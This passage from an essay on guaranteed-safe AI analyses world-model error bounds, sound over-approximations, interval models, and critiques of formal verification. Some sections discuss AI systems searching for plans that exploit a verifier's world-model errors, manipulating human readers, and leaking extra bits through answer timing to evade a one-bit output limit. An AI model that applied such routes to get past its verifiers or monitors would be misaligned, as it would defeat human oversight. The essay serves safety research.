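The survey's bound for total reward grows with the square of the time horizon, because an early error can affect the reward at every later step. This is why some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. The bound on harm grows only in proportion to n, because harm either occurs during the period or does not.

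Engineers have to estimate δ for a real tank from data or expert judgment, and the true distance may be larger than their estimate. Their credence that it is larger has to be added to p + nδ.

### One doubt about the whole model

A credence that the model is wrong combines with the proved bound through the law of total probability:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

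If the model is right, the probability of harm is at most p. If it is wrong, the probability of harm is at most 1. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ p + P(model wrong)

If the proved bound on the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the strongest overall bound anyone can claim is 1.01%, about a hundred times the proved figure. Lowering the proved bound to 1 in a billion only reduces the total to just over 1%.

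*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument about scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

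Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat such rates as a lower limit on serious flaws, because papers are retracted only when others notice a serious problem. They also examined a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The argument had about 30 steps and put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error, more than a million times the reported risk.

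The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ also applies when n counts steps in an argument instead of actions in the world. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In a seven-component fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. If several separate arguments supported the same claim, the case could reach 95% with less confidence in each component.

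Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Formal verification is very good at removing calculation errors. It would not have helped the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, who understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

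Doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability of harm as raise it if the stated probability is moderate. If the stated probability is one in a billion, though, almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that a safety argument can still be good enough even though some doubt always remains, because independent arguments reduce the doubt. If the tank also has an overflow pipe, and a separate argument shows that the pipe alone prevents a flood, then both arguments have to fail before the doubt matters. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The arguments are not independent, however, if both use an inflow rate from the same faulty meter.

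The proof is still useful. If the engineer would have put the chance of failure at 5% without a proof, lowering it to about 1% is a large improvement. But reporting the proved figure as the whole risk is a mistake.

### How much harm a wrong model would cause

The bound p + P(model wrong) assumes that a wrong model always leads to harm. A tighter bound requires estimating P(harm | model wrong), which depends on how the model is wrong.

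In the tank example, the proved bound is 4 in 100,000 and there is a 1% doubt about the model. If the only plausible error is that the valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts, the probability of harm given that error is about 4 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 8 in 100,000, still within the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the plausible error is instead that the inlet pipe delivers 3 units an hour rather than 1, the water would keep rising even with the valve open and would pass 10 within four hours. Harm is almost certain in that case, so the overall risk is about 1%, more than 100 times the risk in the first case, even though the doubt about the model is the same.

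Ord and colleagues consider this the hardest term to estimate. An unlisted error has no known consequences, and an engineer who could describe it would probably have put it in the model. The Brookhaven argument had a flaw that went unnoticed for the accelerator's first five years. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although people could only observe a world that had survived. After correcting for this, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was true despite the flaw.

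Even if the safety argument for an accelerator was flawed, a disaster was still unlikely, because physicists had no particular reason to think that an accelerator would destroy the Earth. We shouldn't assume the same of guaranteed-safe AI, because a gatekeeper is meant for AI systems that people already consider dangerous. If its world model is wrong, the probability of harm could return to what it was before the proof.

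Engineers who do not want to guess can keep the worst-case value. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out what this costs. An expert says that a system's probability of failing when called upon is at most y, and is 1 − x confident of this. The most pessimistic belief that fits the statement gives probability 1 − x to a failure rate of exactly y, and probability x to a system that always fails. The overall probability of failure is then

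(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is nearly the same as adding the doubt, x, to the claimed bound on risk, y. It is slightly more favorable to the engineer than the total-probability bound because x only has to cover the possibility that the true risk exceeds y, and the risk can be below y even when the model is wrong.

The result can't be lower than the doubt x, however small y is. To treat a system's failure probability as 1 in 1,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. To keep the tank within its limit of 1 in 10,000, the expert would need 99.994% confidence in the proved figure of 4 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

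Regulators faced this problem when the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was up for licensing in the early 1990s. Its main protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it. Bishop and colleagues note that it was never clear how confident the regulators had to be, or how they handled the remaining doubt.

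Operation without failure can greatly reduce the worst-case failure probability. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000 can at first claim only a worst-case probability of about 1 in 100. After 50 demands without a failure, this falls to 5.7 in 10,000, provided that the demands are typical of real use and that someone would have noticed any failure. It never falls below the original 5 in 10,000 unless the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

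Bishop and colleagues warn against raising their bound to a power to predict survival over many demands. If the expert has a 1% doubt and y is negligible, raising 0.99 to the power of 100 suggests a 37% chance of surviving 100 demands. But the worst case that fits the expert's statement is a 99% chance, because a system that always fails will fail on the first demand. Putting a doubt about the make of the valve into (1 − ε)ⁿ is the same mistake.

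### Searching for plans that pass

So far, the probability of error has applied to a policy that somebody chose without consulting the model. A guaranteed-safe AI system searches for a policy that the verifier will accept, and this changes the probability that the model is wrong about that policy.

Suppose an AI system generates a million candidate plans, of which 1,000 are safe and useful and the rest are unsafe. The world model passes all the safe plans and wrongly passes 0.1% of the unsafe ones. People would only consider using the plans that pass, and about half of those are unsafe (999 of 1,999).

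A better proof would not help, because all 999 bad plans really are safe within the model. The result depends on how rare good plans are. If half of all candidates were good, only 1 in 1,000 of the passing plans would be unsafe. If only 1 in 100,000 were good, 99% of the passing plans would be unsafe. Good plans are likely to be rare for difficult tasks, which are the tasks people most want AI to help with. To keep the unsafe share below 1 in 10,000 in the original example, the model could wrongly pass no more than about 1 bad plan in 10 million.

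This calculation assumes that the system picks at random among the plans that pass. A system that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome may do worse, as the delivery robot did when it chose the shortcut with the forklifts. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on robot safety filters, notes that prediction errors can make a filter either too cautious or overconfident in unsafe regions. These two kinds of error do not cancel out, because a planner avoids the actions the filter wrongly marks as dangerous but may take those it wrongly marks as safe. This is one reason nobody can infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, as *Towards Safe World Models* warns.

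Robotics researchers have encountered this problem when training controllers inside learned video models. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the model predicts that a robot will grasp an object, but the real robot fails when it takes the same actions. Training rewards the predicted success, so the controller learns to exploit the model's errors. These errors grow as the model builds on its own predictions and as the controller moves away from the behaviour in the model's training data. On held-out recordings, a standard measure of visual error in the paper's own model roughly doubled when the predictions lengthened from 128 to 512 frames.

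To address both causes, they start many imagined runs close to the critical moment of a task, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up, and retrain the model on recordings of the improved controller. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%, starting from a controller trained on few demonstrations. An earlier method that treated the world model as an ordinary simulator reached 50.9% and brought no improvement on the longest tasks. Optimising against a faulty model can therefore still be worthwhile when failures do little harm, such as dropping an object, but these success rates are far below what a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require.

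*HaWMPO* (2026) adds a second learned model that scores how reliable each imagined run is, so that unreliable runs influence training less. This should remove some false successes, although a strong enough search could also find runs that this model wrongly scores as reliable.

More capable AI systems will search harder for vulnerabilities. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every safety or security vulnerability. He meant this as an argument for formal proof, and it is a good one for software, but gaps in the world model are also vulnerabilities, and the proof does not remove them.

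The simulation lemma's bound still holds under this kind of search if δ limits the error for every state and action, because it then covers whichever policy the search selects. An average error, or an engineer's credence about a typical plan, is not guaranteed to apply to the selected plan. In those cases, someone has to reassess the probability of model error for the selected plan, with evidence that was not used to select it.

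## Guarantees that hold for a whole set of models

A world model that gives one exact figure for every quantity is almost certainly wrong. If the tank model gives the valve exactly a 1 in 100,000 chance of sticking, the true chance will differ, if only in a late decimal place. When any such difference counts as an error, P(model wrong) is close to 1, and the bound p + P(model wrong) is too high to guarantee anything.

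GS AI proposals deal with world-model error by using a set of models instead of one. The verifier has to prove the specification for every member of the set. If some member matches the true behaviour of the world, a condition called *coverage*, the proof holds for the world too, even if nobody knows which member that is or how probable each one is. A *sound over-approximation* is a model that allows everything reality can do, and possibly more.

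Let K be the set of models, and let w again be the ideal model that matches reality exactly. If p is the highest probability of harm under any member of K, then

P(harm in the world) ≤ p, provided that w is in K

Someone who is unsure whether w is in K can claim only

P(harm) ≤ p + P(w is not in K)

This bound has the same form as the earlier one, but "the model is wrong" now has a definite meaning, and engineers can reduce the probability of this error by widening the set.

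### A proof that needs no probabilities

Suppose a second tank holds a chemical that warms as it reacts and must stay below 50 degrees. The engineers know only that the chemical warms by 0 to 2 degrees a minute and that the rate can change at any moment. When the temperature reaches 40, the controller switches on the cooler, which takes 3 minutes to start and then removes 3 degrees a minute until the chemical is cold again.

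In the 3 minutes before the cooler starts, the temperature can rise by at most 6 degrees, to 46. After that, the reaction adds at most 2 degrees a minute and the cooler removes 3, so the temperature falls. The tank therefore never gets hotter than 46 degrees. This argument holds for infinitely many possible histories, including one in which the chemical warms steadily by 2 degrees a minute and one in which it hardly warms at all, and it doesn't require a probability for any of them.

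The engineers would have needed to know more to calculate probabilities. Suppose they had treated every rate between 0 and 2 as equally likely. If each batch keeps a constant rate, the probability that the temperature passes 45 is 1 in 6. If the rate changes every minute, independently of the minute before, the probability is 1 in 48. The engineers may not know which assumption is closer to the truth, but the limit of 46 holds under both.

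Nora Ammann uses a similar temperature example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to distinguish accuracy from exactness. The prediction "below 50" can be accurate without being exact. A prediction of 43.7 degrees is exact but probably false. Ammann compares this with a distinction in formal methods, where a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A safety guarantee needs soundness but not completeness.

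Now suppose a contaminated batch warms by 4 degrees a minute. It passes 50 after two and a half minutes and is at 52 when the cooler starts. It keeps warming by 1 degree a minute, because the cooler removes only 3. The proof contains no mistake, but the real tank is outside the set. The engineers could widen the set to include a rate of 4, but then they would have no proof, because the tank overheats in some of the added models.

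The engineers no longer need to know which rate is most likely, but they do need to estimate the probability that the rate ever exceeds 2 degrees a minute, which they can't get from the proof. They can, however, extend the proof to cover more rates, because the same argument works for any rate up to 3 degrees a minute. At 3, the temperature reaches 49 and stays there until the reaction slows. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 3% chance that the rate will exceed 2 and a 0.5% chance that it will exceed 3. Proving the theorem for the larger set lowers the bound on the overall risk from 3% to 0.5% without any change to the tank. A verifier that reported the widest set for which its proof works would therefore be more useful than one that only reported whether the proof works for the set the engineers first thought of.

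Over-approximation can prove that something never happens, or happens with at most some probability. It cannot prove that something is possible, because the extra behaviours it includes may be impossible in the real system. For example, the set of models for the tank includes one in which the chemical never warms, but this doesn't show that anyone could keep the real chemical cold.

### Interval models and credal sets

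Specifications that limit the probability of harm need models that combine probabilities with sets. A common choice is the *interval Markov chain*. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines it as a finite set of states with, for each pair of states, a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving from one to the other in a single step. The verifier calculates the best and worst results that an imaginary adversary could produce by choosing the actual probabilities within these limits.

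For example, engineers might describe the chemical tank with three states: warm (below 40 degrees), hot (40 to 50) and overheated. Each hour, a warm tank becomes hot with a probability between 10% and 20%, and otherwise stays warm. A hot tank overheats with a probability of at most 1%, returns to warm with a probability between 70% and 90%, and otherwise stays hot.

To find the highest probability of overheating within three hours, starting from warm, the verifier lets the adversary choose the worst figure each time. There are three ways to overheat:

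- The tank becomes hot in the first hour and overheats in the second: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2%.
- It becomes hot in the first hour, stays hot in the second and overheats in the third: 0.2 × 0.29 × 0.01 = 0.058%.
- It stays warm in the first hour, becomes hot in the second and overheats in the third: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.16%.

The 0.29 is the highest probability of staying hot that remains after assigning 1% to overheating and at least 70% to returning to warm. The total is about 0.42%. In the best case, the adversary sets the chance of overheating to zero, so the verifier returns a range from 0 to 0.42%.

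If the controller can choose between actions, each with its own limits on the transition probabilities, the model is an *interval Markov decision process*. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses a version in which the adversary chooses new probabilities within those limits at every step. Such a model can cover a valve that corrodes during the day, as long as the valve's chance of sticking stays within the interval.

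The most general of these models is the *credal set*, which can be any set of probability distributions, as in the formal definition of a GS AI system. Intervals are easier to compute with, but they don't record how one probability is related to another. Suppose the valve came from one of two makers. One maker's valves stick with a probability of 1 in 1,000 on cold days and never on hot days, and the other's do the opposite. Over one cold day and one hot day, either valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking. An interval model allows up to 1 in 1,000 on each day, so the adversary can combine the two makers' faults and reach nearly 1 in 500. This bound is still sound, but it is nearly twice as high as necessary. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) obtains tighter bounds than interval models by using a richer family of sets.

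Part of an interval's width often comes from simplification. A tank at 49 degrees is more likely to overheat in the next hour than a tank at 41, but the three-state model treats them as the same. According to *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022), this is safe if the true probability of each move lies within the interval for every exact state that the model groups together. Dividing the temperature into smaller ranges usually allows narrower intervals but gives the verifier more states to check. The alternative is to calculate the simplification error separately and add it to the verifier's result, as with the simulation lemma. *Beyond Interval MDPs* notes that this gives looser guarantees than building the error into the intervals.

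A computer can check this condition if it has an equation for how the tank behaves. The "true probability" in the condition is then whatever the equation gives, so the check establishes only that the three-state model covers the equation. The equation may still describe the tank inaccurately. Without a trusted equation, people can estimate the intervals from recorded runs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this, with a statistical guarantee that has its own assumptions.

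*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory associated with Vanessa Kosoy, applies similar ideas to agents that learn. Each of the agent's hypotheses is roughly a set of distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a plan by the worst result that the set allows. Ammann mentions the theory as one way for a world model to combine ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. Modellers who use it still have to choose which distributions each set contains.

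### How wide the set should be

Anyone can get coverage by making the set wide enough. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* points out that a trivial interval model always exists, in which every probability ranges from 0 to 1. A verifier that uses this model for the chemical tank can report only that the probability of overheating is between 0 and 1. Even a trivial model has to include the right states. If poisonous fumes can escape from the tank but no state describes them, widening the intervals does not help.

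When the specification sets a limit on the probability of harm, each widening of the set raises the proved bound and lowers the doubt about coverage. Take the valve on the water tank, which the controller opens four times a day. The credences in this table are illustrative:

| Highest sticking probability in the set | Proved bound for a day | Credence that the valve is worse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
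| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 1% | 1.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 0.01% | 3.9% |

The narrow set has by far the best proved bound, but the middle set gives the lowest overall risk that the engineer can defend. Choosing well between them requires the credences in the third column, so the engineer still needs a probability of model error, even with a guarantee that covers a whole set of models. All three sums are far above a limit of 1 in 10,000.

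Engineers can also change the system so that the guarantee holds for a wider set of models. If the chemical tank had a cooler that started after 1 minute and removed 5 degrees a minute, the tank would never exceed 45 degrees at any warming rate up to 5 degrees a minute, so the contaminated batch would cause no trouble. Such changes cost money, but they can reduce the risk when better modelling cannot.

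Critics doubt that a useful middle ground exists for the problems that matter most. One commenter on an online post of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues argued that being conservative about an infra-Bayesian model helps little, because the hard part is predicting the world at all. The commenter gave the example of an AI system that writes software. The world model has to distinguish safe code from code that exploits a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not know about. A cautious verifier has to reject all code if the model is too vague to tell the two apart. But the commenter thought that a model precise enough to do so probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI system it is supposed to check.

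Another commenter replied that a world model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI system can produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic answered that almost anything can affect a safety variable, so predicting that variable may be as hard as predicting everything.

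Both are right, but about different specifications. A bridge responds to a few forces, and engineers can put generous limits on each. Whether "this code harms no computer on the internet" is true depends on the details of every program the code might reach. Any set of models wide enough to cover unknown flaws in those programs will include some in which harmless-looking code does damage. The reply works when the danger depends entirely on a few measurable quantities.

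### Deriving the set from physics

The most ambitious way to justify coverage uses physics. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that dangerous machines should check a proof of safety before they act. Without one, a drone would not fly and a chip would not run a program. Such proofs would concern motors, locks and DNA synthesizers as well as software, so they would need mathematical models of matter. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but they list bounding the approximation error and turning it into practical limits on behaviour as a key unsolved problem.

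Level 4 in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues requires proof that a world model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Let X be the set of detailed physical states, and let f : X → Δ(X) be the physical law that says what happens next. Let A be a set of simpler states, such as temperatures in whole degrees, and let g : A → Δ(A) be the simple model's own rule. A relation a : X → P(A) links each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

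f ; a ⪯ a ; g

where the semicolon means "followed by" and ⪯ means roughly "allows no more than". On the left, physics acts for one step and someone then describes the result in simple terms. On the right, someone describes the starting state in simple terms and the simple model then acts for one step. Whatever can come out on the left must also be able to come out on the right. If any arrangement of molecules at 41 degrees can reach 45 within a minute, the simple model has to allow a step from 41 to 45.

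Engineers could build such abstractions in layers, with a model of fluids on top of a model of molecules, which sits on top of a model of atoms. If each layer covers the one below, the top layer covers the bottom one. Engineers could then prove coverage at every layer except the bottom, where they would have to trust that the laws of physics are right and that the starting state is inside the set.

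Trusting the laws is the smaller problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. But a new theory has to reproduce the old one's confirmed predictions to within measurement error, and a set of models can include a margin for that error. Newton's mechanics remained accurate enough for calculations about water tanks after relativity replaced it. An AI system that discovered new physics might find a way to cause effects outside the margin. Ammann excludes this case by limiting the proposals to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The proof then depends on a judgement about the AI system's abilities, and the world model was supposed to make such a judgement unnecessary.

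The starting state is harder because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, people have to infer it from observations, however good their physics is. In the chemical tank, physics determines how fast a given mixture warms, but not what the supplier delivered. If the set includes every mixture that looks right from the outside, some of them contain a contaminant that speeds up the reaction, and the proof fails. If the engineers leave contaminated mixtures out, they need a reason, such as a laboratory test or the supplier's record. Those have error rates, so even the most rigorous kind of world model rests partly on an uncertain inference from data.

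Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that shows how much can depend on the starting state. Someone tampers with a computer chip's design and adds a hidden capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, until it opens a secret way into the system. A model of the chip as a purely digital machine has no variable for the charge. A model based on physics would have one, but a proof would reveal the attack only if the engineers' description of the chip included the capacitor, which the attacker meant to hide from them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protected factories and chips designed for easy inspection, both sensible ways to get better evidence about the starting state.

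They also argue, partly from Gödel's completeness theorem, that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. The theorem establishes that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. The argument works for a machine that the axioms describe completely. With an over-approximation, a missing proof means only that the property fails in some member of the set. The chemical tank can't be proved safe once the set includes a rate of 4, but if real batches never exceed 2, the tank is still safe and an AI system has nothing to exploit.

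### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson's main objection, in an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, is that the guarantees will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann quotes and answers several of Dickson's objections. He agrees that no model is perfect, but replies that a model doesn't have to be, as long as it soundly over-approximates the truth.

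This reply defeats the objection in its simplest form. The model of the chemical tank leaves out nearly everything about the chemical, yet it still yields a true statement about the real tank if the warming rate stays within the limits. But the reply depends on that condition, and Dickson can reasonably ask how anyone would know that it holds. Ammann's main example does not help much. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber on the bat. The developers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound. The robot is good evidence that a crude model can be useful, but an error loses it only a point, and it can make many errors and still win more matches than it loses.

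Dickson also argues that formal guarantees about the physical world need detailed and complete data about initial conditions. Ammann replies that this is true only of models that make exact predictions. The chemical tank example supports her reply. If cooling is ordered whenever the temperature is 40 or more, the proof with rates up to 2 works for any starting temperature below 44, so a cheap thermometer is enough. Her reply works for quantities that somebody has thought to measure or limit, but it doesn't address the contaminated batch, where the engineers didn't know there was anything to measure.

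Dickson illustrates the difference between software and physical systems with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that certain internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they did not prove anything about the landing itself, or even rule out a faulty transistor stopping the computer. Ammann grants that existing verified systems are simpler than the ones GS AI would need, and that they took a great deal of labour. She expects AI assistants to help people write world models for more complicated systems. They may well speed up that work, but people would still need a way to find out whether the models cover the real world.

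Another objection is that GS AI promises certainty where only estimates are possible. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish a limit, such as at most a 1% chance that a component gets too hot. She is right that GS AI does not have to promise a failure rate of zero. However, the total risk combines that proven limit with someone's credence that the model does not cover reality, which makes the total an estimate. Dickson is therefore right that the final number is not certain, though the theorem can still make it much smaller, as Ammann argues.

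Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. A signature can establish that nobody has altered the proof or swapped the controller's software, but someone still has to inspect the valve to check that it is the make the model describes.

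The exchange about viruses shows most clearly what over-approximation can add. Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann answered that this would be necessary only for an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, lets the virus in. Each check concerns a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. Wide sets of models usually rule out some useful options, and this method would reject some useful gene therapies because they have to enter cells to work.

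Ammann has the stronger argument here because she replaces an impossible simulation with a large but finite number of small ones. She acknowledges that the method is still beyond current abilities. It also assumes that the list of surface proteins is complete for every person and every kind of cell, and that the small simulations are accurate. It covers only infection, but DNA can do harm in other ways, such as by giving a bacterium the gene for a toxin.

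### Whether the problem has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argued more generally that a developer who proves safety within a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince everyone that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the specific things that could go wrong and asking why they would or would not happen.

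The talk's main example was a proposal to make DNA synthesizers prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. They assumed that something like a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would only have to prove that it makes nothing outside that list.

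The proposal with a permitted list is much better than the one Hatfield-Dodds attacked, because it replaces a question about all of human biology with a question about a machine and a list. It is less convincing as an account of what the earlier papers proposed. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI system for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, describe an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds read the original proposal fairly, and the permitted list narrows it. The list also moves the biological question to the board, whose members can make mistakes, and blocks every new sequence until they approve it.

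Moving a problem is worthwhile if it makes the problem easier to solve. Before the proof about the chemical tank, the engineers had to ask whether an AI controller would let the tank overheat in any of infinitely many situations. Afterwards, they have to ask whether the chemical ever warms by more than 3 degrees a minute, which a chemist can investigate with a thermometer. For the DNA synthesizer as Hatfield-Dodds understood it, the new question is whether the model covers everything DNA can do to a person, which is at least as hard as the old question. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that GS AI moves the problem, but this is an objection only where the new question is no easier than the old one.

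Omohundro replies more generally that engineers design systems so that simple models are good enough. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that give strong guarantees that their chips will behave as intended. This works for things people design, such as the stronger cooler for the chemical tank, but it doesn't extend to what those things act on, such as a river or an immune system.

The chemical tank has a useful sound over-approximation, and engineers have long written adequate models for aircraft controllers. Hatfield-Dodds's claim, in a comment on Ammann's post, that it is "risible" to call useful sound over-approximations feasible is therefore too strong if taken literally. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, and makes a better point: advocates cite such domains to argue that GS AI is feasible, but cite powerful general AI systems to argue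 that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, could together make society much safer. That is a good reason to build them, but it means giving up on a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought it was too early to ask for one, less than a year after the main paper, and pointed to ARIA-funded projects as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the phase in which operators would have used the results, so this part of the dispute is still unsettled.

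### Human behaviour as a set

People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to represent them with sets as well. The world model would give each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for every combination of them. This avoids the need for a readable and accurate model of the human mind, which would amount to a human-level AI system.

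The method works well when people can affect the system in only a few ways. In the model of the chemical tank, the operator can press any button at any time, so if no button turns off the cooler, the temperature limit holds whatever the operator intends. Ammann adds that many individual choices can average out, as they do in a city's demand for electricity, and she considers GS AI less suited to problems where they don't. But averages are reliable only while people act more or less independently. An AI system that sent every household the same price signal could make them all switch on their heaters at once.

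The effects of an AI system's words on a person are much harder to cover. Ammann writes that GS AI is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post, who agreed broadly with Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A set of models that allows the plant manager to react to any message in any way would be sound but useless. In some of those models, the manager destroys the plant after reading a harmless greeting, so the verifier has to block every message. To permit some messages, the modellers would need to know which reactions are impossible, and no existing theory of human behaviour can tell them.

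Ammann's post contains a partial answer, which limits the AI system instead of modelling the person. The AI system has to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only choose whether to give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information and leaves almost no room for a manipulative message. Another commenter, partly in jest, turned this into an over-approximation of psychology in which people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. They admitted that nobody knows good values for N, and that an AI system could leak extra bits through how long it takes to answer. The bits also add up across questions, so twenty one-bit answers give an AI system about a million possible messages to choose from.

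The one-bit rule is a clever way to reduce deliberate manipulation, but it does not cover human psychology. A correct and unique answer can still harm the person who acts on it, and most of what people want from AI systems, such as advice, designs or essays, has no unique correct answer. The commenter who raised the question had anticipated such a restriction and asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain. Nobody in the thread gave an estimate. The critics are right that GS AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, and Ammann largely agrees with them, conceding that natural language is too open a domain.

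### Whether every method has the same problem

Ammann's last defence is the argument from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from this that if nobody can make a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets some specification, then presumably no method can ensure this.

That conclusion does not follow, because methods can rely on different assumptions. A wide enough, unblocked overflow pipe protects the water tank whatever the valve does. Someone can be confident in the pipe without an adequate model of the valve, the controller or the AI system that trained it. A defender could reply that "the pipe is wide enough" is itself a small world model. The claim is true in that sense, but it then no longer supports the larger models that GS AI would need for a power grid or a human cell.

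Ammann makes a more careful claim, that GS AI does not clearly need more assumptions than other methods, or more doubtful ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject GS AI for having assumptions and then rely on testing, which assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests. It is also enough to support her conclusion, which is only that GS AI deserves serious investment. But someone who wants to use a proved bound of 1 in 10,000 still needs to know whether the chemical will ever warm by more than 3 degrees a minute. They would have to measure some batches to find out, because a rival method's unknown error rate is not evidence about the chemical.

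## Bounding model error with test data

The proof about the chemical tank covers every batch that warms by at most 3 degrees a minute. The engineers can estimate how often a batch exceeds that limit by running some batches and counting the ones that do. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how many batches they run and how closely those batches resemble later ones.

### What a run of successes proves

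Suppose the engineers run N batches and none warms too fast. If the true chance of a fast batch were ε, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 5% and N = 59, this is just under 5%. So either fewer than 5% of batches warm too fast, or the engineers have seen something that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 5% the upper limit on the failure rate at a *confidence level* of 95%. The number of trials needed for any other limit is

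N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

If a system completes N trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N at 95% confidence. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) cites both as targets in use, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. Testing the aircraft target would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

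A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target of 1 in 10,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

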